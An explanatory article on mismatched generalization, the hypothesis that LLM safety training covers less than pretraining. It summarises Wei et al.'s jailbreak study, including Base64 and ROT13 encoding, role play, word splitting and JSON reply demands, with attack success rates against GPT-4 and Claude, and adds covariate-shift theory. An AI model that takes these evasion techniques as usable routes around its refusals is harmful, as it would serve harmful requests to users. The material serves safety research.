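# Mismatched generalization: why safety training can fail where a model's capabilities reach

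## How a language model gets its abilities and its refusals

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding inputs on which that training fails. Mismatched generalization is a proposed explanation. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which named it, argues that a model learns its abilities from a huge and varied body of text and its caution from a smaller, narrower one, so it can respond to some inputs that its safety training doesn't cover.

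### The training stages and their data

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers feed the model text from a very broad corpus and have it predict each next token. Whenever the prediction is off, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the true next token a little more probable. Nobody labels the text, but to predict the next line of a computer program, the model has to learn something about programming, and the same goes for chemistry or tax law. This one task therefore produces a very wide range of abilities, including some that nobody wanted. Much of the text comes from the internet, and the model can absorb its biases and toxic language, as Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy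 of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*.

Most developers keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, shares its data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage behind a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Web pages supply 76% of the tokens, academic papers in PDF form about 14% and program code about 7%, with mathematical pages and encyclopedias making up most of the rest. The web portion started as 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Filters removed spam, adult sites, badly repetitive pages and anything not in English, and 9.7 billion documents remained after duplicates were removed. Even after this deliberate filtering, the corpus spans 24 broad topics,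 several programming languages and a great deal of mathematical notation. The team also doesn't know exactly where the corpus's limits lie, and it ran a second check on the academic papers for foreign-language documents that the first had missed.

Two shorter stages follow. The first, called "midtraining", adds 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-answering. The second uses 50 billion tokens (100 billion for the larger model) to train the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

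Instruction tuning trains a model to answer requests. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model a request with a good answer and adjust its parameters to make that answer more probable. Preference tuning then uses pairs of answers to the same request and pushes the model towards the better one. Earlier projects paid people to rank the answers. Peláez-González and colleagues describe how OpenAI's preference data aimed at helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and how Anthropic had some crowdworkers pick the most helpful reply while others tried to provoke harmful ones, a practice called red teaming. The Olmo team mostly used models instead of people. For many pairs, the preferred answer comes from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model, on the theory that the contrast between the two teaches more than either answer would alone.

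Safety training is the part of this fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse or otherwise handle harmful requests. In Olmo 3, it consists of examples within the fine-tuning and preference data rather than a separate stage. The examples come from three public collections, CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. The table lists, in order, the training stages of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, which answers directly without long reasoning. The percentages come from adding up the counts that Ettinger and colleagues published.

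| Stage | Size | Safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | no separate count |
| Midtraining and long documents | 150 billion tokens | no separate count |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written-out reasoning | 2,268,468 examples (45.4 billion tokens) | 89,642 (4.0%) |
| Fine-tuning on direct answers | 2,152,112 examples (3.4 billion tokens) | 110,295 (5.1%) |
| Preference tuning | 259,922 pairs | 26,671 (10.3%) |
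| Reinforcement learning | 171,950 prompts | no safety category |

If the safety examples are about as long as the others, they total roughly 2 billion tokens across the two fine-tuning stages, or one token for every 3,000 of pretraining. The true share is probably lower, because mathematics problems with long worked reasoning make up much of the fine-tuning data.

Developers also have a reason to limit the amount of safety data, since adding it can weaken a model's other abilities. In a trial on an older Olmo model, the team added safety data to a base of 100,000 general examples, and the average over eight ability tests fell from 29.0 to 27.0, with one coding score falling from 23.2 to 14.0. In a similar trial with reasoning data, however, the average rose slightly, from 39.2 to 40.9.

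Reasoning training, the newest part of the process, teaches a model to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, first learns to imitate reasoning written by other models, then undergoes preference tuning, and finally reinforcement learning on 104,869 prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, a checker scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable. For mathematics, the checker compares the result with the known solution. For code, it runs tests, and for instructions, it verifies that the answer meets every stated condition. For general chat, another language model scores the answers, using instructions that list criteria such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and creativity but do not mention harm. The chat prompts may still include a few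 harmful requests, because some come from Tülu 3, the earlier project that also supplied Olmo's safety prompts.

The order of the stages varies. The Instruct model in the table starts from a checkpoint already fine-tuned on reasoning, because the team found that this improved its scores. The early stages involve far more training than the late ones, and this imbalance looks much more consistent across models. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) compares Olmo 3 with SmolLM3, another open model. SmolLM3 trained on 11.2 trillion tokens before fine-tuning and 37.5 billion during it, a ratio of about 300 to one. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the ratio is about 135 to one. These are only two open models, and the companies with the most capable systems may well put far more into their later stages, but closing a gap this large would take an enormous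 effort.

### What it means for a behaviour to generalize

The amount of training data alone does not determine how widely a model applies what it learned. People learn to look both ways before crossing on a handful of streets and then do it on all the others. A learned behaviour generalizes when it extends to cases that were not in the training data. Any useful model does this constantly, since few of the questions it receives appear word for word in that data. To measure generalization, researchers have to keep test questions out of the training set. The Olmo team deleted any fine-tuning example that contained at least half of a test question's eight-token sequences, so that a good score would reflect more than memorization.

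The distribution of the training data is the mix of cases it contains, meaning which kinds occur and how often. An input is in-distribution if it resembles that mix and out-of-distribution if it does not.

Suppose a manager teaches a new cashier to ask for proof of age when someone buys beer, wine or spirits. She handles an unfamiliar brand of beer correctly because it looks like the ones she practised on. Then a customer brings an alcoholic lemonade in a bright can that resembles a soft drink, and she sells it without checking the customer's age. The can is outside the distribution of her age-check lesson but within that of her scanning lesson, which covered anything with a barcode. She learned both skills well, but the scanning lesson applied to a wider range of products. If the manager had explained the reason for the rule instead of just naming three kinds of drink, she might have caught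 the lemonade too, without any extra training time.

An input is out-of-distribution only relative to a particular stage of training. Text in an unusual encoding, for example, may be familiar from pretraining but entirely new to safety training. Inputs also differ in how far they are from a stage's training data, with no sharp line between inside and outside the distribution.

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model learned a skill that generalized only partly. Reinforcement learning trained it to obey checkable conditions on its answers, such as a word limit. It scored 88.8 on IFEval, a test whose kinds of condition also appeared in that training, but 39.7 on IFBench, which the team kept as an unseen test. Some of that difference must come from IFBench being harder, since other developers' models show a similar drop, but a model that had learned to obey any condition a user sets should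 not lose half its score. More training on the same prompts made the skill generalize further. When Ettinger and colleagues later ran the reinforcement learning on the reasoning version for about three times as long, its IFBench score rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while its IFEval score rose only from 89.0 to 93.8.

Peláez-González and colleagues argue that no safety preference dataset could feasibly cover everything in a model's pretraining data. Safety training therefore gives no direct guidance for some kinds of input, and the model's behaviour on them is hard to predict. That behaviour may still be safe, because a refusal learned on a few thousand topics might extend to these inputs as well.

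### Refusals, jailbreaks and the rate that counts them

A refusal is a reply that declines to do what the user asked, with or without an explanation. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model do what its developers trained it to refuse. Some authors also use the word for tampering with the model's parameters, but questions of generalization concern how an unchanged model responds to different text.

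Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, sent in a given form, that the model answers instead of refusing. Wei and colleagues classified every reply as a refusal, an on-topic answer, or "unclear", which included replies that missed the point because the model had not understood the input. They did not grade the answers for accuracy, so a useless answer and an expert one counted the same. A study that used a stricter definition, or made several attempts per request and counted the best one, would get a different rate from the same model.

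We can learn little from a rate alone, even a carefully counted one. In an invented example, three models each answer 30 of 100 harmful requests in the unusual form.

| Answered, out of 100 | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, unusual form | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The same harmful requests, sent plainly | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless requests, unusual form | 95 | 95 | 35 |

Model A answers 28 of the same requests when they are in plain English, so the unusual form accounts for only two of the thirty points, and the model's safety training is poor in general. For Model B, the form accounts for 29 points. Its answers to harmless requests show that it can read the form about 95% of the time, so it answers roughly a third of the harmful requests it understands (30 out of 95) and refuses the rest.

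Model C has the same headline rate, and its refusals have nearly vanished. It can read only about 35 requests in 100, and it answers 30 of those, or 86%. What protects it in the remaining cases is incomprehension. Give it a better grasp of the form, enough to read 95 requests in 100, and at the same proportion it would answer about 81 of them. Its attack success rate would go from 30% to 81% although nothing had happened to its safety training. (The arithmetic assumes that the model understands harmful requests as often as harmless ones, which an experimenter would want to check.)

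Researchers do not always run both controls. Wei and colleagues built the plain-form control into their larger test set by keeping only requests that neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3, the two strongest models they tested, would answer when asked directly. If either model later answers one of the 317 remaining requests in a different form, the change of form must be at least part of the reason.

The harmless control also guards against the opposite mistake. A model that refuses everything in an unfamiliar form has an attack success rate of zero, but it has learned to reject the form without recognizing harm. Safety data can teach this if it pairs short task requests almost only with refusals. To avoid that, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, includes benign prompts beside the harmful ones and mixes in ordinary instruction data. A low attack success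 rate on harmful requests, together with a high rate of proper answers to harmless requests in the same form, would show that safety behaviour carries over.

With both controls in place, one pattern remains that neither poor safety training nor incomprehension explains. A model that refuses a request in plain English may answer the same request in another language or an encoding, even though tests with harmless questions show that it understands that form about as well as English.

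## The hypothesis of mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues published an explanation for this pattern in July 2023 and presented it that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They argue that because pretraining covers much more than safety training, there are inputs on which the model can still use its knowledge and follow instructions but fails to refuse. It then responds without regard for safety.

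The definition requires an input to be both out-of-distribution for safety training and within reach of what the model learned in pretraining. A string of random characters meets only the first condition, since it is unlike anything in the safety data but the model can't do anything with it. A request for bomb-making instructions in plain English meets only the second, since the model understands it easily but safety training covers it well.

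### The argument

The argument for the hypothesis starts from evidence that fine-tuning changes little of what a model knows. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers that people prefer. The two versions scored equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and OpenAI concluded that the model's exam abilities came mainly from pretraining. If the same holds for dangerous knowledge, safety training leaves that knowledge in place and teaches the model when to withhold it. That training then has to generalize to every form a request might take.

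There are many such forms. OpenAI translated MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, into other languages. In 24 of the 26 languages it tested, including Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, GPT-4 beat the best English score of any earlier model. A safety team that wanted the model's refusals to match its capabilities would need to cover all of these languages, as well as every cipher, file format and programming language the model had learned.

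Safety training uses far less data than pretraining. Olmo 3 has roughly one token of safety data for every 3,000 tokens of pretraining data, and *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), a study from OpenAI, used about 6,700 safety-related prompts for reinforcement learning. A small dataset can still be varied, but it can also have gaps, as *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic's study of attacks on its models, shows. Anthropic had trained those models partly on Python code, yet the researchers saw no attacks that used the models' ability to write programs. They thought that inviting more experts to take part might have produced some. Safety training that used only those conversations would not have covered malicious code.

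Refusals could still carry over into the gap, and developers had claimed that safety training generalizes across languages. Instruction-tuning data is narrow too and probably contains little or no encoded text, yet a large model can follow encoded instructions. The difference in size between pretraining data and safety data therefore can't fully explain why safety training fails there. Instruction-following must also generalize further from its training data than refusal does. Wei and colleagues say that this happens and that greater scale can make it worse, but they don't explain why.

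*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports a similar difference in two other settings, a flying drone and a language-model agent that manages customer records. Student models learned to imitate either a safe teacher or an unsafe one. They copied both about equally well on their training tasks, but the safe teacher's behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new tasks. This is some support for the missing step, though imitating a careful teacher on a new task is a different problem from refusing a disguised harmful request.

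### How Wei and colleagues tested it

The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. All three models are long out of date, so the results are now historical. Companies often update a model without changing its name, so the team queried the OpenAI models within six days (26 April to 1 May 2023) and Claude in the days that followed.

They sent each harmful request in 30 ways, including the plain request as a control. The others included encodings, odd formats, four popular jailbreaks from a website where people share them, and combinations of techniques.

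The first test set held 32 requests: all 16 examples that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-4 in its report, and 16 that the team adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming data. The companies had used such examples to guide their safety training, so the models should have been well prepared for them. For the second set, GPT-4 wrote 500 harmful requests. Removing near-duplicates left 338, and removing those that a model answered in plain form left 317. The team didn't look at this set until it had finished collecting data, and it tried only the three strongest methods on it.

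Wei and colleagues labelled about 5,500 replies by hand. They counted a reply as a refusal if it declined the harmful part of a request and did only a harmless part. An on-topic reply counted as unsafe only if the labeller also judged it harmful.

Such judgements can change the measured success rate considerably. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automatic evaluators over the same 1,040 replies from two models. The evaluators' attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human reader using a written guideline found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The evaluators disagreed about only 112 replies, but these included most of those the human had marked as successes. Comparisons within the 2023 study are more reliable, because the same people applied the same rule to every form of request.

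The team also checked whether its results depended on always taking each model's most probable reply. It reran the three best methods on GPT-4 with random sampling, five times per request. The strongest method fell from 94% to 84%, and the order of the three stayed the same.

### Encoded text

Base64 is a standard way to write any data using 64 plain characters, and email programs use it for attachments. Wei and colleagues reasoned that large models learn to read it during pretraining, and that safety training probably contains nothing so unnatural. They tested several variants using Base64. Each cell gives the share of the 32 requests that received an unsafe answer, followed by the share of unclear replies in brackets.

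| Form | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 3% (3%) | 0% (0%) | 3% (0%) |
| Request and reply both encoded | 34% (0%) | 38% (6%) | 3% (91%) |
| Only the request encoded | 9% (3%) | 0% (3%) | 0% (47%) |
| Only the reply encoded | 6% (0%) | 3% (3%) | 0% (91%) |
| Encoded request with no other text | 16% (3%) | 3% (3%) | 0% (100%) |

With everything encoded, GPT-4 answered 11 of the 32 requests, compared with one in plain English, and Claude answered 12, compared with none. The requests were the same, so the encoding must have made the difference. The hypothesis was meant to explain this pattern, in which encoding a request changes the outcome even though the model can read it. GPT-4 clearly could, because it also answered a harmless encoded question correctly.

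The measurements are rough, though. With only 32 requests, 11 unsafe answers are compatible with a true rate between about 20% and 52%. The harmless control was a single question, which is too little to measure how well a model reads. Claude got that question wrong when it was fully encoded, even though it gave on-topic answers to 12 harmful requests encoded the same way.

GPT-4 also refused the other 21 encoded requests. In one example from the study, it decoded a request about money laundering, wrote it out in English and declined to help. Its safety training therefore reached encoded text most of the time, but not reliably.

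Safety training may never have included the form a harmful request arrives in, but that alone does not explain why the request gets through. If it did, encoding the request should be enough, whatever the reply looks like. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 answered three of the 32, two more than in plain English, and Claude answered none. When only the reply was encoded, GPT-4 gave two unsafe answers and Claude gave one. When both were encoded, GPT-4 gave 11 and Claude gave 12, far more than the two effects added together.

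The likely reason is that a model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Wei and colleagues inferred that the partly decoded text at the start of a reply steers the model towards refusing. Once GPT-4 has written "money laundering" in English, it is again writing the kind of text that its safety training covered. If the reply is also in Base64, the English words never appear, and the model would have to refuse in Base64, which it has probably never practised doing.

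A supporter of the hypothesis can explain this by saying that the coverage gap involves the form of the reply as well as the form of the request. That reading of the numbers seems reasonable to me, but it introduces a rival explanation. A demand for a particular kind of reply is an instruction, and the model may be obeying it instead of refusing, which would be a case of competing objectives. Wei and colleagues noticed the overlap and compared the effect with prefix injection, their main example of competing objectives. Competing objectives may therefore account for part of the effect in the best-known case of mismatched generalization.

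They also concluded that encoding the request mattered more than encoding the reply. The direct comparison is inconclusive: GPT-4 gave three unsafe answers when the request was encoded and two when the reply was, while Claude gave none and one. GPT-4's five unsafe answers to the encoded request with no other text are better evidence.

### What a larger model can read

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an unsafe answer to only 3% of the fully encoded requests, the same rate as in plain English. This was lower than GPT-4's rate because GPT-3.5 Turbo did not understand the encoded requests. Its replies were unclear 91% of the time, it failed the harmless question in all four encoded forms, and in one example it replied that it could not understand the input.

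The "unclear" label is important here. Wan and colleagues found that 14 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed measured success by searching replies for refusal phrases. This method counts a confused reply as a successful attack unless the reply contains such a phrase. It could have ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo, which couldn't read the question, among the least safe models in the study.

Other demanding inputs gave similar results. When the harmful words were split into pieces, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers 34% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 9%. The three methods that combined several techniques succeeded on 56% to 94% of requests with GPT-4 and on at most 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Role play showed the opposite pattern, with the most successful of the popular role-play jailbreaks working on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4. Wei and colleagues concluded that some vulnerabilities appear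 only once a model is large enough, and expected more of them as models became more capable.

GPT-4's results on ROT13, a simple cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, show a model partway through this change. GPT-4 gave unclear replies to 20 of the 32 requests in ROT13, refused seven and answered five. It therefore answered about 42% of the 12 requests it apparently understood, which is close to its rate on fully encoded Base64. Twelve replies are too few for a precise figure, but they suggest that GPT-4's overall rate on ROT13 was only 16% mostly because it read the cipher poorly.

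The comparison can't show that size itself is the cause. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 doesn't give the model's size, training data or training method. Safety training differed too, as OpenAI said that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. The results do show that attacks in an unusual form that rarely succeed against one model can succeed more often against a newer model that has learned to read that form.

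### Role play and targeted training

Claude v1.3 is close to a test of what happens when a developer fills one gap in its safety training. Anthropic's red-teaming study had described "roleplay attacks", in which a user asks the model to play a malevolent character, so the company knew about them by 2022. Wei and colleagues inferred from the study and Anthropic's documentation that Claude had been trained against harmful role play.

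The results fit that inference. The role-play jailbreak that worked on 75% of the curated requests with GPT-4 worked on none with Claude. On the 317 held-out requests, it worked on 86% with GPT-4 and again on none with Claude. A second role-play jailbreak worked on 53% of requests with GPT-4 and none with Claude. Wei and colleagues write that every role-play attack failed on Claude, although in their own results one of the four worked on three of 32 requests (9%). Claude also refused the harmless question about the unicorn in two of the four role-play forms. In those cases, it seems to have learned to reject the role play itself, whether or not the request was harmful.

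Outside role play, Claude did no better than GPT-4 on several forms of attack and worse on some. It gave unsafe answers to 47% of requests when the harmful question was mixed in with unrelated ones, and to 59% when the sensitive words were split up. At least one method succeeded for each of the 32 requests. On the held-out set, at least one of the three strongest methods succeeded for 99% of requests with Claude and 96% with GPT-4.

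Wei and colleagues took this to mean that targeted training is not enough. Training a model against one kind of attack protects it against roughly that kind, and users can switch to another. The result is good evidence that coverage matters, because the model was safest where the developer had apparently done targeted training. The strongest methods, though, combined encoding with techniques that rely on competing objectives, so the 99% figure shows that Claude was easy to break but gives very little evidence about which of the two causes was responsible.

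### Other inputs, and data that nobody outside could see

The 2023 study lists many possible gaps in safety training besides Base64. Some inputs disguise individual letters, as Morse code does, and others disguise words, with Pig Latin or polite synonyms. A user can also translate a whole request into another language or ask the model to invent its own disguise. Some requests use no disguise, such as one for an article in the style of a particular website. Peláez-González and colleagues point out that models that accept images need safety training for images too.

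The table gives the share of the 32 requests that received unsafe answers in some of these forms.

| Type of input | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful question among unrelated requests | 44% | 47% |
| Request for an encyclopedia article | 38% | 0% |
| Reply required in JSON, a data format | 34% | 9% |
| Disguise that the model devises itself | 22% | 12% |
| Vowels removed | 16% | 6% |
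| Letters replaced with similar-looking symbols | 9% | 0% |

The rates differ too much for "unlike the safety data" to fully describe what goes wrong. GPT-4 could read text with symbols in place of letters, since it answered the harmless question in that form, yet it refused 84% of the harmful requests. Its safety training evidently generalized to that form, but it generalized less well to a list of unrelated requests in ordinary English. Claude refused every request for an encyclopedia article and GPT-4 did not, which might reflect a difference between the two companies' data or something else. The JSON result is also hard to classify, because Wei and colleagues list unusual reply formats as examples of mismatched generalization but class the method they tested as "style injection", which they had introduced under competing objectives.

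To sort this out, a researcher would need to know what the safety data contained, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept theirs private. Wei and colleagues therefore had to infer what was missing, mostly from how strange an input looked and whether the model failed on it. This risks circularity, because a gap in the data can't explain why the model answers if the answer is the only evidence of the gap. The team acknowledged that they had only indirect confirmation of their hypotheses and asked for open replications.

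One way around the problem is to build the gap deliberately. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) does this in an artificial setting, where each input combines a symbol for a task with some text. The researchers left certain task symbols out of the safety data but, for each one, included a different symbol with exactly the same meaning. This copies the situation where safety training covers a harmful request in English but not in another language. Because the researchers chose what to leave out, they knew where the gap was before testing.

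Models with public data allow a different check, and the results complicate the hypothesis. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started with 75 small models of a billion parameters each, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 data mixes. They gave each model the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order, and measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts.

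Two models from the same pretraining run failed on almost exactly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 (1 would be perfect agreement). Two models from separate runs on the same data, with the same safety training, agreed less, at 0.811. Changing the pretraining data as well lowered the correlation only slightly, to 0.779. The data had more effect on how often a model failed, accounting for about half of the variation in overall failure rate between models.

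Which inputs get through seems to depend partly on chance differences between pretraining runs. If coverage alone decided it, two models with identical data should fail on nearly the same inputs. But when Chang and colleagues repeated one run on different hardware, with the same starting parameters and the data in the same order, the new models agreed with the original barely more than models from separate runs do. These models are tiny by current standards, and most of the prompts were ordinary English jailbreaks rather than encodings or rare languages that the safety data lacked. A correlation of 0.811 also means that the models still had a great deal in common. Even so, the result is a reason to be careful with the individual percentages for GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, each of which came from a single model. A second GPT-4, trained from scratch on the same data, might have been weak against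 a somewhat different set of inputs.

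## Covariate shift as a formal statement of the hypothesis

Mismatched generalization is closely related to covariate shift, which statisticians studied long before safety training for chatbots existed. In covariate shift, the inputs change between training and use, but the correct answer for each input stays the same. Stating the hypothesis in these terms gives it exact conditions and makes clear what it has to assume besides a gap in the safety data.

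### The definition and the importance weight

Let x be an input and y the correct response to it. P(x) describes how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) describes which response is correct for a given input. Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. For safety training, x is a user's request, and we can simplify y to either refusing or answering. Users send a different mix of requests from the one in the safety data, but refusing is the correct response to a request for help with fraud in both cases.

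Pollsters correct for a mild form of this problem. If pensioners make up 40% of the people who answer a survey but only 20% of the population, the pollster counts each pensioner's answers half. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) applies the same idea to fitting a statistical model. Each training example gets an importance weight:

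w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

Here p_use(x) is the probability of input x in use, and p_train(x) is its probability in the training data. An input that is three times as common in use as in training gets a weight w(x) of 3. The weighted average of failures on the training data then equals the failure rate in use, because p_train(x) times w(x) equals p_use(x).

The correction fails when p_train(x) is zero, because the formula divides by zero and there is no training example to attach a weight to. The method therefore works only if the support of the training data, the set of inputs with non-zero probability, includes everything that users send. Otherwise, the weighted average omits the missing inputs.

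Shimodaira also found that, with very large samples, the ratio above is the best weight if the model cannot represent the true rule exactly, and the ordinary unweighted fit is best if it can. A large language model is extremely flexible, so a change in the proportions of inputs that the safety data already covers may affect it fairly little. A shift to inputs with no coverage at all can matter more, because flexibility doesn't determine which of the many rules that fit the data is right.

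### An invented example with three regions

Suppose that harmful requests fall into three regions: ordinary English, languages that are rare in the safety data, and encoded text. The numbers in this example are invented. The failure rate in each region is the attack success rate there.

| | Ordinary English | Rare languages | Encoded text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of safety data | 95% | 5% | 0% |
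| Share of harmful requests in use | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Importance weight | 0.95 | 1.8 | undefined |
| Failure rate | 1% | 10% | 35% |

A developer who tests the model on held-out safety data measures an average failure rate of 1.45% (0.95 points from English and 0.5 from the rare languages). In use, the average is 2.15%, of which encoded text contributes 0.35 points. Importance weights would raise the developer's estimate to 1.80%, but they cannot account for the failures on encoded text, because the held-out data contains none.

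These averages are all low, but none of them applies to a user who wants a harmful answer and can choose how to ask. That user sends only encoded requests and succeeds 35% of the time. If the model failed on every encoded request, the developer's test would still give a failure rate of 1.45%, and the average in use would rise only to 2.8%.

Adding a few encoded examples to the safety data makes the weight finite but not very useful. If encoded text made up 0.01% of the data, its weight would be 100, and a set of 10,000 examples would contain about one encoded example. The estimate for the whole region would depend on whether the model refused that single request.

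### How badly a rule can fail in a new domain

Importance weighting requires training data that covers every kind of input seen in use. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, looked for a guarantee without that condition. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on one group's email (the source domain) and then used on a new user's inbox (the target domain). For safety training, the source is the safety data, the target is any other mix of requests, and the rule h is how the model decides which requests to refuse.

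They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h that the learner could choose satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½D(S, T) + 4√((2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′) + λ

The left-hand side is the rule's error rate on the target. The terms on the right are as follows.

- ε_S(h) is the rule's error rate on the source.
- D(S, T) measures how different the two domains look to the kind of rule the learner can choose. Any two such rules disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. D is twice the largest difference between those shares over all pairs of rules.
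- The square-root term allows for error in estimating D from m′ unlabelled inputs from each domain. The number d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the set of rules is.
- λ is the combined error, source plus target, of the single rule that does best on both domains together. If no rule can handle both, λ is large and good results on the source promise nothing.

To derive the bound, let g be the best joint rule. On the target, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree. They disagree on the target at most ½D more often than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½D plus λ, where λ is the sum of g's errors on the source and the target. Estimating D from a sample adds the square-root term.

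In the three-region example, if the mix of requests within each region stays the same, the share of requests in any set of inputs differs by at most five percentage points between the safety data and actual use. If some rule also handles all three regions perfectly, λ is zero and the bound is 6.45%, compared with a true rate of 2.15%. For the user who sends only encoded text, ½D can reach 100 points, which puts the bound above 100%. The bound then rules out no rate, including the 35% in the table.

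For a real language model, the bound is too loose to be useful even in the easy case. If d is as large as the number of parameters, 7 billion for the smaller Olmo 3 model, the square-root term alone stays above 100% until m′ reaches about 7 trillion prompts. The result is still useful for separating the possible causes of failure. The model may be bad at refusing even on its safety data, the new inputs may look different to it, or there may be no single rule it can represent that works on both the safety data and the new inputs.

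The same paper covers training on a mixture of source and target examples. If target examples get a share α of the weight, the mixture's error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½D + λ). Distance matters less as α grows, which is the formal counterpart of filling a coverage gap. Anthropic's apparent training of Claude v1.3 against harmful role play would be an example.

### What covariate shift does not guarantee

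The right answer to a harmful request is the same in every language and encoding, so covariate shift holds, but this does not guarantee that safety training will generalize. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) studied a learner that gets labelled examples from the source and only unlabelled ones from the target. They proved that covariate shift plus a small distance between the domains is not enough to guarantee success, and neither is covariate shift plus a small λ. For every learner and every sample size, there is some labelling of the target on which the learner has at least an even chance of being wrong at least half the time. A small distance and a small λ together are enough, with or without covariate shift.

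One of their constructions shows why. It uses a row of closely spaced points, where only the odd-numbered points occur in training, all correctly labeled 0, and only the even-numbered points occur in use, all correctly labeled 1. Covariate shift holds only because no point occurs in both settings, so none can change its label. The training data would be the same if the even-numbered points were all labeled 0, so no learner can tell which situation it is in. The result essentially holds even if each even-numbered point has a tiny probability in training, since a finite sample will almost never include it.

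Importance weighting can also increase error. In one of the paper's examples, reweighting the training data towards the target inputs reduces the error from 100% to nearly zero. Another example has the same training data and the same unlabelled target inputs, but the correct labels in the target region are flipped, so reweighting raises the error from zero to nearly 100%. A developer who has only unlabelled examples of how people phrase requests could not tell in advance whether reweighting would help or hurt.

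These theorems concern the worst possible labelling, and refusal is a much easier case. A harmful request is still harmful when translated into Welsh, and a model that represents the two versions similarly has a good chance of refusing both. GPT-4 refused 21 of the 32 harmful requests that Wei and colleagues encoded in Base64, which a model that had not learned how the labels carry over would be unlikely to do. The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee that refusals will carry over, but they do not imply that refusals will fail to, so how often they do in practice has to be measured.

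### Measuring the shift

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, measured the distance between a safety dataset and AdvBench, SorryBench and HEx-PHI, three public collections of harmful requests that researchers commonly use to evaluate refusals. They built the dataset from 10,931 preference pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt.

They used a classifier two-sample test. A separate program converted each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a simple classifier used those numbers to predict whether the prompt came from the training data or a test set. The classifier's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random training prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was 0.998 for AdvBench, 0.978 for SorryBench and 0.964 for HEx-PHI. When they split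 the training data in half and used the classifier to separate the halves, the AUC was 0.503.

This is close to the earlier theory's method for estimating distance, which treats two domains as further apart the more easily a classifier can separate them. But D depends on whether the model's possible refusal rules treat the domains differently, and a classifier can separate prompts by phrasing that has nothing to do with harm. In Kumar and colleagues' own results, easy separation was a poor guide to failure. AdvBench was the easiest test to separate from the training data, yet after standard preference training it drew the fewest harmful answers of the three tests from two of the three models, Llama 3 (15.6%) and Yi 1.5 (2.1%), and the most from the third, Qwen3 (45.9%).

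The team also sorted the prompts by type of harm and compared standard preference training with its own method, which presents the pairs in three stages, from easy to hard. The models were versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi 1.5 without their original safety training. The table shows selected categories, with harmful answers pooled across the three models.

| Harm category | Share of training prompts | Share of test prompts | Harmful answers, standard | Harmful answers, staged |
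|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 24.8% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 11.4% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 6.4% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 11.8% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Advice that only a professional should give | 1.3% | 3.2% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Sexual abuse of children | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All categories under 5% of training | 14% | 39% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
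| All other categories | 86% | 61% | 16.5% | 4.4% |

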